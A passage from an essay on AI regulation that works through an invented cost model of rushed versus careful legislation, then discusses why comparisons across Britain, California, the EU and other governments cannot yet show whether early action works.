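An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an AI harm costs £100 million a month, and a good law would end it. Parliament can pass a law immediately, with a probability *q* that it is badly designed. A bad law prevents nothing, costs £50 million a month, and lasts 36 months before Parliament repeals it. Alternatively, Parliament can take 24 months to write a law that certainly works, but by then the public may have lost interest, so it has only a 60% chance of passing. Over five years, the average benefits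 in millions of pounds are:

- careful law: 0.6 × 36 × 100 = 2,160
- crisis law: 6,000(1 − *q*) − 1,800*q* = 6,000 − 7,800*q*

The crisis law is better if *q* is below about 49%. If the careful law were certain to pass, that limit would fall to 31%. If a sunset clause ended a bad crisis law after 12 months, and Parliament always renewed a good one, the limit would rise from 49% to 58%. So people who trust legislators to stay interested should prefer to wait, while those who expect attention to fade should accept a crisis law with a sunset clause.

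A government can also reduce *q* by preparing a draft policy before a crisis. The academics advising Newsom worked in a year without an emergency, and California could choose from their recommendations that year.

### Four cases and no control group

Even classifying these governments as early or late is difficult. Britain was early with testing but late with legislation. California was the first American state to pass a frontier safety law, but did so a year later than its legislature wanted.

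Chance can easily produce a pattern in so few cases. Suppose two governments act early and two act late, timing makes no difference, and each has an even chance of appearing successful. Both early governments would appear to succeed and both late ones to fail about 6% of the time, and the reverse would happen equally often. Timing would therefore appear to decide the outcome one time in eight by chance alone.

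The four cases also affect one another. A few companies sell much the same frontier models in all four, so a developer that fixes a fault for European regulators or British testers may fix it for customers in Texas too. A country without a law can benefit from other countries' laws and conclude that it never needed one. None of the four has had a catastrophe that would show whose protection was better, and most of the rules are new. California's law is less than a year old, and the AI Office has had its full powers over general-purpose models for only four months.

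Europe's delayed rules may eventually provide better evidence than its rules for frontier models. Employers use AI to screen applicants under local law, and suppliers can adapt the screening software to each country. Researchers could send matched applications to employers in the EU and Britain before and after the rules take effect in December 2027, and check whether unfair rejections fall further in the EU. They would need to start collecting the baseline results now.
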